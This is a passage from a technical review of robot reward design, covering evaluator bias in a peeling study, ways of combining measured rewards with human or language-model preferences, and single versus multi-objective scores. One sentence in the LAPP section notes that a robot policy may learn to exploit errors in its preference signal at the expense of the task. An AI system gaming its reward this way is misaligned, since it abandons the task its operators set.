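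Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, recommend a different arrangement, in which the evaluator isn't the person who gave the demonstrations, because someone who works closely with the robot knows how to set up a scene so that it succeeds. They also recommend writing down the success criteria beforehand and alternating between policies within one session, without telling the evaluator which is running. Three of them once watched a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate before putting the cup down, and knock it over. Two thought it had failed and the other thought it had succeeded.

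Success in the peeling study depends on a similar judgment. A score of 3 means "too short" and a score of 4 means "short, thick", but the scale gives no length in centimetres to separate them. An evaluator who expects the finetuned policy to do well might give a borderline strip the higher score. With five trials, one such decision moves the success rate by 20 percentage points. This bias is unlikely to explain a gap between scores of 1.4 and 7.1, since even a generous grader wouldn't mistake a gouge for a long, thin strip. The potato scores are closer together, so bias could more easily explain the difference between them.

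Testing the policies in the same session also matters. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested a shirt-folding policy that succeeded in 13 of 20 trials. After someone reorganised the lab, they retested it from the same starting positions and it failed all eight trials. If the base policy's results came from the earlier ten-trial study, the effect of a change in lighting or a different batch of apples would look like an effect of the reward.

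Other teams already run blind tests on real robots. Toyota's researchers grouped trials into bundles, and in each bundle every policy attempted the same starting arrangement, in random order. They ran 50 trials per task, policy and condition. Separate reviewers checked about 27% of the trials and disagreed with the recorded success or failure in 2.3% of cases. The tasks had yes-or-no milestones, so reviewers would probably disagree more often about how a peel looks. *The Gaussian Is Enough* (2026) uses the same bundled design.

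A robot can't peel the same patch of potato twice, but one potato has room for about six strokes. Each policy could make one or two of the strokes, in random order, and the expert could later score photographs of the strips without knowing which policy cut each one. This would require little more than the existing tests and would also cancel out differences between potatoes.

### Unfamiliar produce, and two versions of the paper

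Lin and colleagues also tried policies on vegetables and fruit that were absent from their training data, with ten trials each:

| Trained on | Tested on | Success | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cucumber | Zucchini | 50% | 24–76% |
| Apple | Pear | 90% | 60–98% |
| Potato | Daikon radish | 80% | 49–94% |

The weakest result is on cucumber and zucchini, the pair that looks most alike. Lin and colleagues suggest that zucchini has firmer skin and softer flesh than cucumber, so switching between them changes the forces on the blade more than switching from apple to pear. If so, similar appearance is a poor guide to whether a peeling policy will transfer.

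In the abstract of the March 2026 version and on their project page, Lin and colleagues reported that the policies kept "over 90% success rates" on produce from unfamiliar categories. The lower figures, which appear in the body of the same paper, add up to 22 successes in 30 trials, or 73%, with an interval of 56% to 86%, so bad luck in testing can't easily explain the gap. Even counting the three familiar kinds at 100% brings the average only to 87%.

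The November 2026 revision corrects this. Its abstract lists the three transfer results separately, and the text describes them as transfer to "selected held-out produce" rather than general transfer between categories. The word "selected" is important because policies failed on other combinations, such as cucumber to apple and apple to potato. The revision also adds the confidence intervals and the number of trials for each experiment. It still claims an improvement of up to 40% from preference-based finetuning, which has less statistical support than the transfer to pears.

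The transfer tests don't show whether the reward improved the peels. Lin and colleagues give no results for the base policies on pears or daikon, so a residual policy trained on one person's grades of apple peels could have helped on pears, made no difference or done some harm. The cucumber policy apparently had no preference-based finetuning.

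## What other ways are there to join measured signals with human preferences?

In the peeling study, Lin and colleagues used a weighted sum and chose by hand how much thickness counts relative to the overall look. Other researchers have used a person's scores or comparisons to set that balance, and some have used a language model for part of the judging.

### A forerunner in food cutting

Sawhney (2021), in *Learning to Perceive and Manipulate Diverse Food Materials Through Interaction*, a master's thesis from Carnegie Mellon University, trained a robot arm to cut food, first with a formula as the reward and later with one person's scores. A person guided the arm through each type of cut. The robot then tried 115 variations on that movement over five rounds, and after each round it shifted its policy towards the variations with the highest reward. The formula was

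$$R = -0.1F_y - 0.15F_z - 10d_x - 100d_y - 10d_z - 100d_{\text{up}} - 0.2t.$$

$F_y$ and $F_z$ are the highest sideways and vertical forces. $d_x$, $d_y$ and $d_z$ are the largest movements along the blade, across it and vertically, $d_{\text{up}}$ is the largest upward movement, and $t$ is the time the cut took. Sawhney set $t$ to 200 when the blade didn't cut all the way through, so a failed cut lost 40 points. Otherwise, the formula favours quick cuts with little force and little movement. It doesn't measure how the slice looks, partly because a bad cut often ruined the food still in the gripper but left the slice looking fine.

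The experiments covered three types of cut on six foods, including carrots and bananas. In 17 of the 18 combinations, at least 95% of the cuts in the final round went all the way through. The exception was a drawing cut on tomato, which succeeded only 65% of the time.

For that cut, Sawhney replaced the formula with a learned reward. A person watched the robot and scored the quality of its cuts from −2 to 2. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches an uncertainty to each prediction, learned to predict those scores from the same forces, movements and times that the formula had used. To save the person effort, the program requested a score only if it could change the next policy enough. It checked this by calculating how much the policy would change if the cut's true score were one standard deviation above or below the prediction. The person scored 28 of the 115 cuts in one experiment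 and 24 in another. In both experiments, the robot completed every cut in the final round.

The robot ended up pressing with about 17 newtons in both experiments, compared with 4.6 under the formula. Sawhney infers that the person put less emphasis on avoiding high forces. But the formula's weights may have been fine, and the search may simply have missed a better press in five rounds. Pressing 13 newtons harder lowers the formula's reward by about 2 points, while failing 35% of the time lowers it by an average of 14, so a firmer press would already have earned a higher reward if it had prevented the failures. Tomatoes also kept slipping out of the gripper, which made the results noisy.

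A second test gives better evidence that a person's scores can change how a robot cuts. This time the person scored potato cuts for speed, and 33 scores were enough to raise the final downward force from 9.4 to 20 newtons. Both rewards led to complete cuts every time, so the difference was one of style. (Sawhney takes the higher force as the sign of a faster cut.)

With this design, nobody has to choose weights for force, movement and time, because the person's scores determine them. But the reward model's only inputs are those measurements. If two cuts produce the same readings but one leaves a ragged slice, both get the same reward, even if the person scored them differently.

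### A formula that comparisons correct

Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, keep the formula and add a learned correction:

$$\hat r(s,a) = r^0(s,a) + r'\big(s,a,r^0(s,a)\big).$$

Here $s$ is the situation, $a$ is the robot's action, and $r^0$ is the *prior*, a reward that exists before anyone makes comparisons. A neural network outputs the offset $r'$. Training applies the Bradley-Terry loss to $r^0 + r'$ but changes only the offset. The residual policy in the peeling study has the same structure, except that it corrects actions instead of rewards.

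Suppose the prior is minus the distance, in metres, between the robot's hand and a button, so a hand 30 centimetres away gets −0.3. If people keep choosing clips in which the hand approaches from the front, the network might learn an offset that adds 0.2 to frontal positions and subtracts 0.2 from others. The prior rewards the robot for approaching the button even at the start of training, before the network has learned anything from the comparisons.

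The network's last layer keeps the offset between −1 and 1 at every step, so comparisons can shift the gap between two steps by at most 2. The offset can reverse the order of two steps whose prior values differ by 0.8, but not of two whose values differ by 3. How far people can overrule the formula therefore depends on the size of the prior relative to this bound. Cao and colleagues scale down any prior whose values have a standard deviation above 1, so people can usually overrule it. An engineer who never wanted a good-looking peel to make up for a gouge could instead make the penalty for gouging larger than the offset could cancel.

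The prior can come from several sources. Some priors are hand-written distances, such as from hand to object or from object to goal. Others come from a network that learned to recognise behaviour resembling demonstrations by an already trained program. The language model GPT-5 wrote the rest as reward functions, given a one-line description of the task and the simulator's source code. The researchers sampled five versions, kept the one that ran best, and never revised it.

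GPT-5's formula for a simulated walking robot shows why a written reward may need correcting. It gave up to 1.0 for walking at the right speed, 0.5 for being upright and 0.5 for having the right height, so a robot that stood still collected half of the available reward. The simulator's own reward multiplies posture by speed, which makes standing still worth much less. The offset had to cancel part of the formula's reward for standing before the robot could learn to walk from the comparisons, and training was slower than with a simple hand-written prior for staying upright. On the simulated arm tasks, though, GPT-5's formulas were the best of the three kinds of prior.

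A learned prior can also be finetuned on the comparisons. In Button-press, a simulated task in which an arm presses a button, this reached only 20% success, compared with 100% for the same prior with an offset. Switching the loss from fitting demonstrations to fitting comparisons made the gradient fall almost to zero, so the reward model stopped learning. An offset avoids this switch because it is trained on comparisons from the start.

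The researchers also reversed the hand-written prior, so that it rewarded the arm for staying away from the button. Success still reached 100%. If the reversed prior adds 0.2 where the original subtracted 0.2, an offset of −0.4 restores the original value, and that is well within the bound. In a door-unlocking task, the reversed prior made training slower than with PEBBLE, a standard method that learns the whole reward from comparisons.

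A sensible prior helped most when comparisons were scarce or wrong. When the researchers cut the comparisons from 5,000 to 500, PEBBLE's success on Button-press fell below 60%, while success with the hand-written and GPT-5 priors stayed at 85% or more. When they reversed 10% of the comparisons at random, success was still 99% with the hand-written prior, compared with 16% for a method without a prior. With 15% reversed, success was 46% with the hand-written prior and 2% for the method without one.

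In all of these tests, the teacher was a script that looked up the simulator's hidden reward for two clips and chose the clip with the higher reward. The tests therefore show how well an offset recovers a known reward, but provide little evidence about human preferences.

In the one experiment with people, five volunteers made 400 comparisons in a task where the arm opens a window, and the arm learned faster and succeeded more often with a prior than with PEBBLE. Each volunteer saw two animations side by side, with each clip's total reward printed above it as a tie-breaker, which may have biased some answers towards the simulator's reward. But Cao and colleagues describe comparisons in which most volunteers chose the clip with the lower total because the other one looked clumsy or indirect. An offset is meant to capture this kind of judgement. The researchers measured only how often the window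 opened, though, so we don't know whether the trained arm moved in a way the volunteers liked better.

They also ran policies on a real arm, a Franka Panda, after training them entirely in simulation. The table gives success rates at the last point they tested:

| Task | Comparisons only (PEBBLE) | Comparisons and a prior |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a block | 95% | 100% |
| Push a block to a target | 90% | 95% |
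| Pick up a block and carry it to a target | 0% | 95% |

The script supplied these comparisons too, so no person judged anything the real arm did. The paper describes each figure as an average over 100 attempts, but some of the earlier results, such as 33.3%, are impossible with 100 attempts, though they could all come from 60. Either number is enough to show the prior's effect on the third task, where the robot never succeeded without it and nearly always succeeded with it. The prior for that task was only the distance between hand and block, which doesn't measure carrying.

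### Adding the preference afterwards

Jian, Wei and colleagues, in *LAPP*, also add two rewards together, but at a different point:

$$r = \beta\, r_p + r_E.$$

The environment's reward $r_E$ is an engineered formula, such as one that rewards following a speed command. The predicted preference $r_p$ comes from a network trained on comparisons, and an engineer sets its weight $\beta$.

A person writes an instruction, such as that a four-legged robot should walk with a bounding gait, and the language model GPT-4o mini makes all the comparisons, choosing the better attempt in each pair. Its input is numbers such as speed, body height and which feet touch the ground, with no video. A full training run costs about $3 in fees. The design therefore combines a measured signal with a language model's interpretation of what a person wants.

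The order of the steps matters more than the similar formulas suggest. A residual reward model fits the sum to the comparisons, so the offset supplies only what the formula lacks. LAPP fits $r_p$ to the comparisons on its own and adds the formula afterwards. Suppose the labels favour attempt A over attempt B 73% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of 1 in the Bradley-Terry model. A's final lead then depends on what the formula says:

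| A's lead in the formula | A's final lead, residual model | A's final lead, LAPP with β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| −0.6 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| −1.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 |

As long as the offset stays within its bound, the residual model always produces the lead that the comparisons imply. LAPP counts a preference twice when the formula already reflects it, and a strong enough formula can override the preference, as in the last row. The double counting is likely common, because the instructions to the language model also describe the main goals of the environment's reward.

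The right value of $\beta$ depends on the units of the formula. Jian and colleagues set $\beta$ to 1 for every task except a backflip, where some terms in the environment's reward are large. For that task they used 50. Comparisons also don't fix the scale of a learned reward, and LAPP retrains its preference network throughout training, so the same $\beta$ may give the preference more influence at some times than at others.

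The training loss limits the damage from bad labels by assuming that the language model answers at random 15% of the time. This changes the predicted probability of an answer from $P$ to $0.85P + 0.075$, which is never below 0.075. A single label can therefore add at most 2.59 to the loss, however small $P$ is, whereas the ordinary loss has no upper limit.

In simulation, the added preference changed how the robot moved. With the environment's reward alone, a four-legged robot took 2.8 steps a second at a set speed. An instruction to step quickly raised this to 4.5, and an instruction to step slowly lowered it to 1.7. In the backflip task, after the same preparatory training, the robot turned a full 360 degrees with the preference and an average maximum of 49 degrees without it. The preference also raised success rates by 3 to 7 percentage points in three tasks with two robot hands. A real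 robot then walked with either a trotting or a bounding gait, using policies from the simulator.

A poor preference signal can also make a working reward worse. In a task where one hand holds a kettle and the other a cup, the environment's reward alone led to 92% success, and LAPP's full method led to 99%. When Jian and colleagues used a simpler preference network, or trained the network on attempts from the whole run instead of only the latest ones, success first rose and then fell to about 20%. The robot may learn to pursue errors in the preference signal at the expense of the task.

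### Choosing between scores that a machine wrote

People do less in CLIFT, a method that trains a humanoid robot from its own attempts. A vision-language model writes detailed scores, and a person's comparisons determine which ones to keep.

Chen and colleagues began with 100 pairs of attempts, drawn from human demonstrations (including failed ones) and from the first version of the policy. One expert watched each pair side by side from three camera angles and chose the better attempt based on task completion, clean grasps, smooth motion and safe contact.

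GPT-5.5 then scored frames from each attempt on a scale from 0 to 100. Its instructions listed milestones, each with a score, and visible failures. A frame that showed any of those failures had to get 0, whatever the robot had achieved earlier. The researchers shuffled the frames so that the model had to judge each one by its content, without assuming that later frames show more progress. They repeated this 12 times for every attempt, which gave 12 slightly different sequences of scores.

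A program picked one sequence from each set of 12 so that the sequences' totals agreed with as many of the expert's choices as possible. For example, if the expert preferred attempt A to attempt B, the sequence for A should have a higher total than the sequence for B. A smaller vision-language model was trained on the picked sequences and then served, without further changes, as the reward model for all three tasks.

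This produces a score for every sampled frame from only 100 human answers, but the answers constrain the scores rather weakly. The 100 pairs contained about 200 attempts, so nearly every attempt appeared in just one pair. With 12 sequences for each attempt, each pair has 144 combinations, and usually many of them give the preferred attempt the higher total, which is all that the expert's answer requires. The paper doesn't explain how the program chooses among them. An expert's answer can therefore correct the machine's ranking of two attempts, but it can't show which second of an attempt was clumsy. That information comes from GPT-5.5 and from the people who wrote its instructions.

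The robot's policy was a version of Google's Gemini Robotics model. Outside researchers can finetune it only by sending examples to a service, and they have no access to its weights or its loss. That rules out reward-weighted cloning, so Chen and colleagues put the reward into the examples as a tag. For each short stretch of action, a program searches every other attempt for the frame that looks most similar to the one where the stretch begins. It keeps the matches that are close enough and adds up the predicted rewards over the next 1.8 seconds, giving slightly less weight to later ones:

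$$G = \sum_{t=t_0}^{t_0+H} \gamma^{\,t-t_0}\, r_t.$$

A stretch is tagged "positive" if its $G$ is higher than that of 70% of the similar cases, and "negative" otherwise. The policy is trained on both kinds of stretch and on the demonstrations, which are always tagged "positive". When the trained policy controls the robot, every request includes the tag "positive", so the policy produces the kind of action that had that tag in training.

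Comparing attempts in similar situations makes the standard fair. If a plate is already slipping, saving it may earn only a modest reward, but that can still be more than most other attempts earned from the same point. Unlike the trajectory-centred advantage in the peeling study, this comparison is between attempts, so it keeps the differences between good and bad ones.

Each round consisted of 100 attempts per task, followed by tagging and retraining. These are the success rates before the first round of retraining and after the second:

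| Task | Before | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Pack an object into a box | 93% | 100% |
| Put a bottle into a carrier | 70% | 98% |
| Pass a plate from hand to hand | 53% | 96% |

Each figure comes from 100 trials, so even the smallest of these gains would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.01). The robot also learned to retry after a failed insertion, which no demonstration had shown. Practice can add such behaviour because it produces new recordings.

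The test was easy in that every trial used one of five to ten fixed object layouts, depending on the task, and the test attempts also became training data for the next round. By the end, the policy had trained on 200 attempts from the same layouts used to test it. Its success rate could be lower with a plate in a new position.

It is also hard to tell how much the human comparisons contributed, because the researchers didn't test a reward model trained on GPT-5.5's scores without the expert's selection. They tested a version that kept only the best 30% of whole attempts, without tags, and it did about as well on the two easier tasks but reached roughly 84% on the plate, compared with 96% with tags. Tagging short stretches seems to help most when many attempts fail, since a failed attempt can still contain a good grasp. The strength of the starting policy also matters a great deal, since the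 same procedure with a different base policy, $\pi_{0.5}$, raised success on the plate only from 5% to 30%.

The expert judged grasps, smoothness and safety as well as completion, but the results measure only task completion, so they don't show whether the robot's motion became smoother.

### Training one network on progress and comparisons

In the designs so far, people or machines judge attempts at the task the robot is learning. *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a general reward model trained on more than a million recordings from people and 21 kinds of robot. Given a video and an instruction, the model estimates how far the task has progressed at each frame.

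For a successful demonstration, the training target is simply the share of the video that has gone by, $p_t = t/T$. A frame halfway through should score 0.5. This costs nothing to label, but it doesn't work for a failed attempt, because there is no obvious number for a robot that nearly placed a cup and then knocked it over. It is much easier to say that the attempt was worse than a successful one. Robometer therefore also learns from pairs, with the loss

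$$L = L_{\text{pref}} + L_{\text{prog}} + L_{\text{succ}}.$$

The first term trains the network to predict which of two videos better follows the instruction, the second to predict progress, and the third to predict whether the task is complete. All three have equal weight. The reward never uses the predicted preference directly. Comparisons affect the reward only because the same network makes all three predictions, so learning to tell good videos from bad ones changes the features that the progress estimate depends on.

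A program built the pairs from existing recordings, without new human preference labels. It paired successes with failures of the same task, and videos of the right task with videos of a different task. It also played part of a successful video backwards, so that the robot appeared to undo its work, and counted the reversed version as worse than the original. A few of the pairs rely on human judgement, because some recordings came with progress scores from RoboArena evaluators.

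To find out what the comparisons added, the researchers tested versions of the model on new recordings from three institutions. The ranking score below is the share of pairs of attempts in the right order minus the share in the wrong order:

| Training | Ranking score | Average gap between successes and failures |
|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Progress and comparisons | 0.54 | 0.24 |
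| The same, with failed attempts added | 0.64 | 0.32 |

The gap is the difference in final predicted progress, on a scale from 0 to 1. Comparisons helped even before the researchers added failed attempts, which suggests that a model learns little about failure from progress labels on successes alone. A model trained only on successful videos can do well by estimating how much time has passed.

The rewards also worked on a real arm. At most 45 minutes of reinforcement learning raised a policy's success rate from 20% to 85%, compared with 55% using the rival model RoboReward. Each figure comes from 20 trials, so the difference between 85% and 55% might be due to chance (p = 0.08). On a two-stage task, the policy reached 70% with these rewards and 20% with RoboReward, a difference that is much harder to attribute to chance (p = 0.004).

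For peeling, the automatic pairs share a weakness with Grana's progress scores, since they distinguish finished from unfinished work but not neat from ragged work. Liang and colleagues also cut every video down to eight frames so that the model can't use length as a sign of quality, but a brief tear could fall between two frames. The same loss would also work with human comparisons of finished peels, which could teach the model about appearance.

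### Who sets the balance?

These designs differ most in who decides how much each signal counts, and in what happens when the signals disagree.

| Design | Who or what sets the balance | Which signal wins a conflict | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned cutting reward (Sawhney) | One person's scores | The person's scores, if the measurements can tell the cuts apart | 24 to 33 human scores per experiment |
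| Residual reward model (Cao and colleagues) | Comparisons, within the offset's bound | Comparisons, unless the formula's gap is too large | 400 human comparisons in one test, 500 to 10,000 scripted ones in others |
| LAPP (Jian and colleagues) | An engineer, through $\beta$ | Whichever has the larger difference after weighting | No human labels, and repeated labelling by a language model |
| CLIFT (Chen and colleagues) | The authors of the scoring instructions, then one expert | The rule that visible failures score 0 | 100 human comparisons for three tasks |
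| Robometer (Liang and colleagues) | Equal weights in the training loss | No fixed rule | No new human comparisons, but over a million recordings |

The numbers of labels aren't directly comparable. Sawhney's model took only a handful of measurements as input, so a couple of dozen scores could cover most of what the robot did. CLIFT's 100 comparisons were enough only because GPT-5.5 had already learned what a dropped bottle looks like from enormous amounts of other data. It may be much worse at telling a good potato peel from a mediocre one.

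CLIFT's rule about failures resembles the peeling reward's threshold for excessively thick cuts. In both, people decided in advance that nothing can make up for certain faults. CLIFT's rule applies before the expert chooses. If GPT-5.5 follows its instructions, a frame with a visible failure gets 0 in all 12 sequences, so the expert's choice among them can't raise that frame's score.

LAPP and the residual models were trained mostly in simulators, where a robot can make thousands of attempts while new comparisons arrive. Peeling has no simulator like this, but Lin and colleagues could still fit a residual reward to the strokes they already have. The thickness values would be the prior, and comparisons of finished peels would replace both the table of overall scores and the weight $\alpha$. At the pace White and colleagues measured for short clips, 400 comparisons would take about 46 minutes.

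Because Lin and colleagues train the robot with reward-weighted cloning, the human comparisons would then have almost no effect on what it learns to do. Suppose that two peels are equally thick, one whole and one torn, and that people choose the whole one 88% of the time. That corresponds to a lead of 2 in total reward, or about 0.004 per step over the 460 steps of a stroke. Reinforcement learning that maximises the total would respond to this lead. Reward-weighted cloning weights each step by the reward at that step alone, so with a $\beta$ of 5 the steps of the whole peel would count only 2% more than those of the torn one.

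## Should different kinds of quality be merged into one score?

Each of the designs above trains the robot on a single reward, no matter who sets the balance between its parts. The alternative is to keep a separate score for each quality, such as speed, care or appearance, and choose the balance just before the robot does the job.

### The case for one number, and the case against

Merging the scores keeps training simple. Reward-weighted cloning needs one weight for each recorded action, and reinforcement learning needs one total to maximise. With two separate scores, neither method could rank a fast, ragged peel against a slow, clean one. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives the most direct argument for a single score, Sutton's reward hypothesis, which holds that any goal can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of one reward. Engineers usually merge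 scores with a weighted sum. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) notes that this is easy to understand because people can state the weights as percentages.

*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) objects to how engineers choose those weights. An engineer guesses some values, trains the system, watches what it does and adjusts the weights until the behaviour looks acceptable. The engineer therefore decides the trade-off for the people it affects, and the result may be far from the best available. For example, one research team trained a controller to engage a clutch quickly and smoothly with a single reward, and got acceptable results. A later team tried several ways of combining the two goals and found better controllers.

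A merged score also hides why a robot did something. If a robot breaks a vase, its merged score may show only that swerving would have scored 3.451 points lower. Separate scores could show that swerving would have saved the vase but made a collision with the dog 0.5% more likely. The owner could then say that the estimate was wrong, or that the risk was worth taking. Hayes and colleagues add that a robot trained on one set of weights needs more training when people change their minds.

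### What a weighted sum cannot choose

Suppose a robot sets tables, and each attempt gets a score from 0 to 1 for speed, $s$, and for care, $c$. The merged reward is

$$r = w\,s + (1-w)\,c.$$

The weight $w$ fixes the exchange rate between speed and care. With $w = 0.25$, a gain of 0.3 in speed raises the score as much as a gain of 0.1 in care. The same rate applies to a robot that barely touches the plates and to one that is chipping them, although most people would give up much more speed for extra care in the second case.

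Some good compromises never win, whatever the weight. Say the robot can work in three ways:

| Way of working | Speed | Care | Merged reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rushed | 1.0 | 0.0 | $w$ |
| Slow | 0.0 | 1.0 | $1-w$ |
| Brisk | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The brisk way is *Pareto optimal* because no other row beats it on both qualities. But its reward is only 0.4, and one of the two extremes always gets more, since either $w$ or $1-w$ is at least 0.5. If the brisk way scored 0.6 on both qualities, it would get the highest reward for any $w$ between 0.4 and 0.6.

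In *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, Shah and Jeewa (2025) show that merging scores can miss most of the best compromises. They used a standard test in which a simulated submarine collects treasure. More distant treasures are worth more but take longer to reach, which gives ten Pareto-optimal compromises. Training with 11 different weightings of value against time found only two of the ten, both at the extremes. A method that kept the two scores separate during learning found nine.

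However, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* that weighted sums can reach every Pareto-optimal policy if the policy may choose at random. A robot that rushes half its tables and takes its time over the others averages 0.5 on both qualities, which beats the brisk robot's 0.4. That may be fine for a factory, which cares about averages, but a family that wants one table set would get either chipped plates or a long wait. The weight also can't set how often the robot rushes, because at $w = 0.5$ every mix of rushed and slow earns the same reward.

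A single number can pick the brisk way if it isn't a sum. Tchebycheff scalarisation, which Qiu and colleagues recommend, looks at how far each quality falls short of its best possible value and minimises the largest weighted shortfall:

$$\max\{\,w(1-s),\ (1-w)(1-c)\,\}.$$

With $w = 0.5$, the rushed and slow ways both get 0.5 and the brisk way gets 0.3, so the brisk way wins. The drawback is that most reinforcement learning adds up rewards step by step, and the largest shortfall over a whole attempt isn't a sum of per-step rewards. A closely related formula also did worse than the weighted sum in Shah and Jeewa's second test, where it found fewer compromises. According to *GraphAllocBench* (2026), most reinforcement learning methods that merge objectives still use weighted sums for their simplicity.

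Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) argue in *Scalar reward is not enough* that one number can't represent some priorities, such as a strict order in which no amount of speed makes up for any loss of care. This holds when scores vary continuously. If there are only a few possible grades, a large enough weight on care produces the same order, as the weight on thickness does in the peeling study.

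### Comparing attempts on one quality at a time

*Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) keeps the qualities separate at every stage, from labeling to the finished policy. The Stanford team argues that people often can't say which of two attempts is better overall. For example, when a robot plates toast, one attempt may use the gripper's fingers instead of the spatula, which is unhygienic, while another uses the spatula but drops the toast.

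In their method, annotators watch two complete attempts side by side. On each of several *axes*, such as speed or hygiene, they pick the better attempt or call a tie. Training ignores the ties. Annotators named the axes in their own words for the toast task, but the researchers chose them beforehand for the other three real tasks (setting a table, folding shorts and putting a cube in a bowl).

On the toast task, annotators compared 295 pairs and made 1,477 judgements, about five per pair, using 41 labels. Many of the labels are synonyms, and the researchers sorted them into six topics, of which plating quality, hygiene and speed were the most common. The policy used five axes, so a person or a program still had to decide which labels meant the same thing.

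A single reward model covers every axis. It is a vision-language model that receives a question, such as what the score for hygiene is, followed by images from the attempt. Because the axis is part of the text, the model can apply what it learned about "fast" to "speed". After each image, it outputs a score based on everything up to that point, and the scores add up to the reward for the attempt:

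$$r(\tau, l) = \sum_{i} g(o_{1:i},\, l),$$

where $\tau$ is the attempt, $l$ is the name of the axis and $o_{1:i}$ are the images so far. Training applies the Bradley-Terry loss to each axis separately, so nobody has to decide how many seconds a clean slice of toast is worth.

The researchers then score every recorded attempt on every axis and standardise the scores,

$$z_k = \frac{r(\tau, l_k) - \mu_k}{\sigma_k},$$

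where $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and standard deviation on axis $k$. A $z_k$ of 2 means two standard deviations better than the average attempt. They add these numbers to the robot's written instruction and train the policy to imitate all the attempts, good and bad. A recording in which the robot grabbed the toast with its fingers might have "hygiene: −2.1" in its instruction. The policy therefore learns which actions go with low hygiene as well as which go with high hygiene, and when the robot is working, a person enters the scores they want. CLIFT's "positive" and "negative" tags work in a similar way, but each tag has only two values and covers all the qualities at once.

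The team can repeat the cycle by running the new policy, comparing its attempts and retraining. When the task was folding shorts, annotators' labels in early rounds were mostly about whether each fold happened at all, and in later rounds they were about wrinkles and alignment.

Annotators produced labels about 1.85 times as fast when they gave several judgements per pair instead of a single overall preference, because they watched each pair of videos only once. But with five labels per pair, each pair took about 2.7 times as long as it would with a single preference, so the method saves time only if the extra labels are useful.

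### How well did separate axes work?

Torne and colleagues tested each policy in about 20 attempts per task. Two baselines used their training method with a single score learned from overall preferences. One had the same number of video pairs as their method, and the other had roughly as many labels, except on the shorts task, where matching the number would have cost too much. "Imitation plus successes" adds the robot's own successful attempts to the demonstrations.

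| Method | Set table | Plate toast | Fold shorts | Cube in chosen bowl | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate axes | 94% | 70% | 55% | 81% | 75% |
| Overall preference, more labels | 77% | 10% | 30% | 19% | 34% |
| Overall preference, same pairs | 64% | 0% | 25% | 43% | 33% |
| Imitation plus successes | 65% | 30% | 25% | 29% | 37% |
| Imitation only | 68% | 15% | 10% | 33% | 31% |

The average lead of 38 percentage points over the next best method, imitation plus successes, comes partly from the cube task, which tests whether a person can tell the robot which of three bowls to use. The baselines had no way to receive that request, and a random choice would be right a third of the time. Without the cube task, the averages are 73% and 40%, a lead of 33 points.

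The clearest evidence about labels comes from the toast task, where the robot succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts with separate axes and in 2 of 20 with a policy trained on a similar number of overall preferences (p < 0.001). Separate axes also did better on the shorts task, with 11 successes against 6, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.20).

The robot also followed instructions it had not needed during training. Its 81% on the cube task means it usually used the requested bowl, and the same policy handled all three bowls without retraining.

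### Did keeping the scores apart make the difference?

Torne and colleagues ran one baseline, only in simulation, that comes closer to testing the effect of merging the scores. *Weighted regression* uses the same reward model, with the same labels on the same axes, but averages the axis scores and uses the average for reward-weighted cloning.

In the first task, the robot puts bread and then a can into the correct boxes without dropping either. In the second, it places a square nut on the right one of two pegs as quickly as possible. The demonstrations for the second task include fast and slow placements on the left peg, but only slow ones on the right. The last column shows results for the same policy when it has to use the left peg instead. The figures for the pegs are successes per 300 time steps.

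| Method | Rearrange objects | Right peg | Left peg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate axes | 84% | 1.19 | 1.24 |
| Overall preference, more labels | 79% | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Overall preference, same pairs | 73% | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Weighted regression | 18% | 0.83 | 0.09 |
| Imitation plus successes | 9% | 0.71 | 0.00 |
| Imitation only | 4% | 0.71 | 0.25 |

The training method, rather than merging, probably explains most of the fall from 84% to 18% on the first task. Weighted regression also changes how the policy learns, since it weights attempts instead of giving the policy a target score. The overall-preference policies do get a target, and they reached 73% and 79% with a single score. The gap between 79% and 84% is smaller than the standard error of either figure.

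The weighting may also have been too extreme. Torne and colleagues describe averaging the scores, but their printed formula uses the exponential of the sum. With five axes, the sum is five times the average, so an attempt whose average is 1 point higher than another's would get 148 times the weight instead of 2.7 times. Training would then depend on very few attempts.

In the peg task, merging itself seems to matter more. Policies trained on a merged score were much slower than the one trained on separate axes, whether people merged the qualities in their heads or a program averaged them. With separate axes, the policy could be asked for "right peg" and "fast" together, although no demonstration combined the two. It averaged 253 steps on the right peg, compared with 392 for the better overall-preference policy, and was faster there than any demonstration.

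A single score did allow some steering, enough to choose between two pegs but not to control speed as well. In Torne and colleagues' results, the overall-preference policies placed the nut on the left peg in at least 96% of attempts, although the paper describes them as unable to switch to that peg on request. Presumably the policies had learned to associate a low overall score with the left peg.

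To isolate the effect of merging, the researchers would need to train a policy with one target for the average of the axis scores instead of several targets, using the same labels, reward model and training method as the full system.

### A dial without human labels

People don't need to compare attempts on a quality that a computer can measure. *Learning Quality-Controllable Robot Policies with Iterative Hindsight Relabeling* (Kang, Shin and colleagues, 2026) uses formulas for qualities such as speed, smoothness and the tilt of a tray. A program scores every successful demonstration and sorts them into four equal groups, numbered from 0 (worst) to 3 (best). The policy learns to imitate all of them, with the group number as an extra input. To get a fast attempt, the user asks for group 3.

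A policy trained this way is mostly limited to the range of the demonstrations, so the researchers extend that range in rounds. In each round, they run the robot with a request for best-group performance, keep the successful attempts and measure what each actually achieved. They then sort all attempts, old and new, into four groups again and retrain from scratch. As better attempts accumulate, the standard for the best group rises. In a simulated task where a robot fits a square nut over a peg, demonstrations took an average of 240 steps. After five rounds, successful attempts took 120 steps, and 82% of attempts succeeded.

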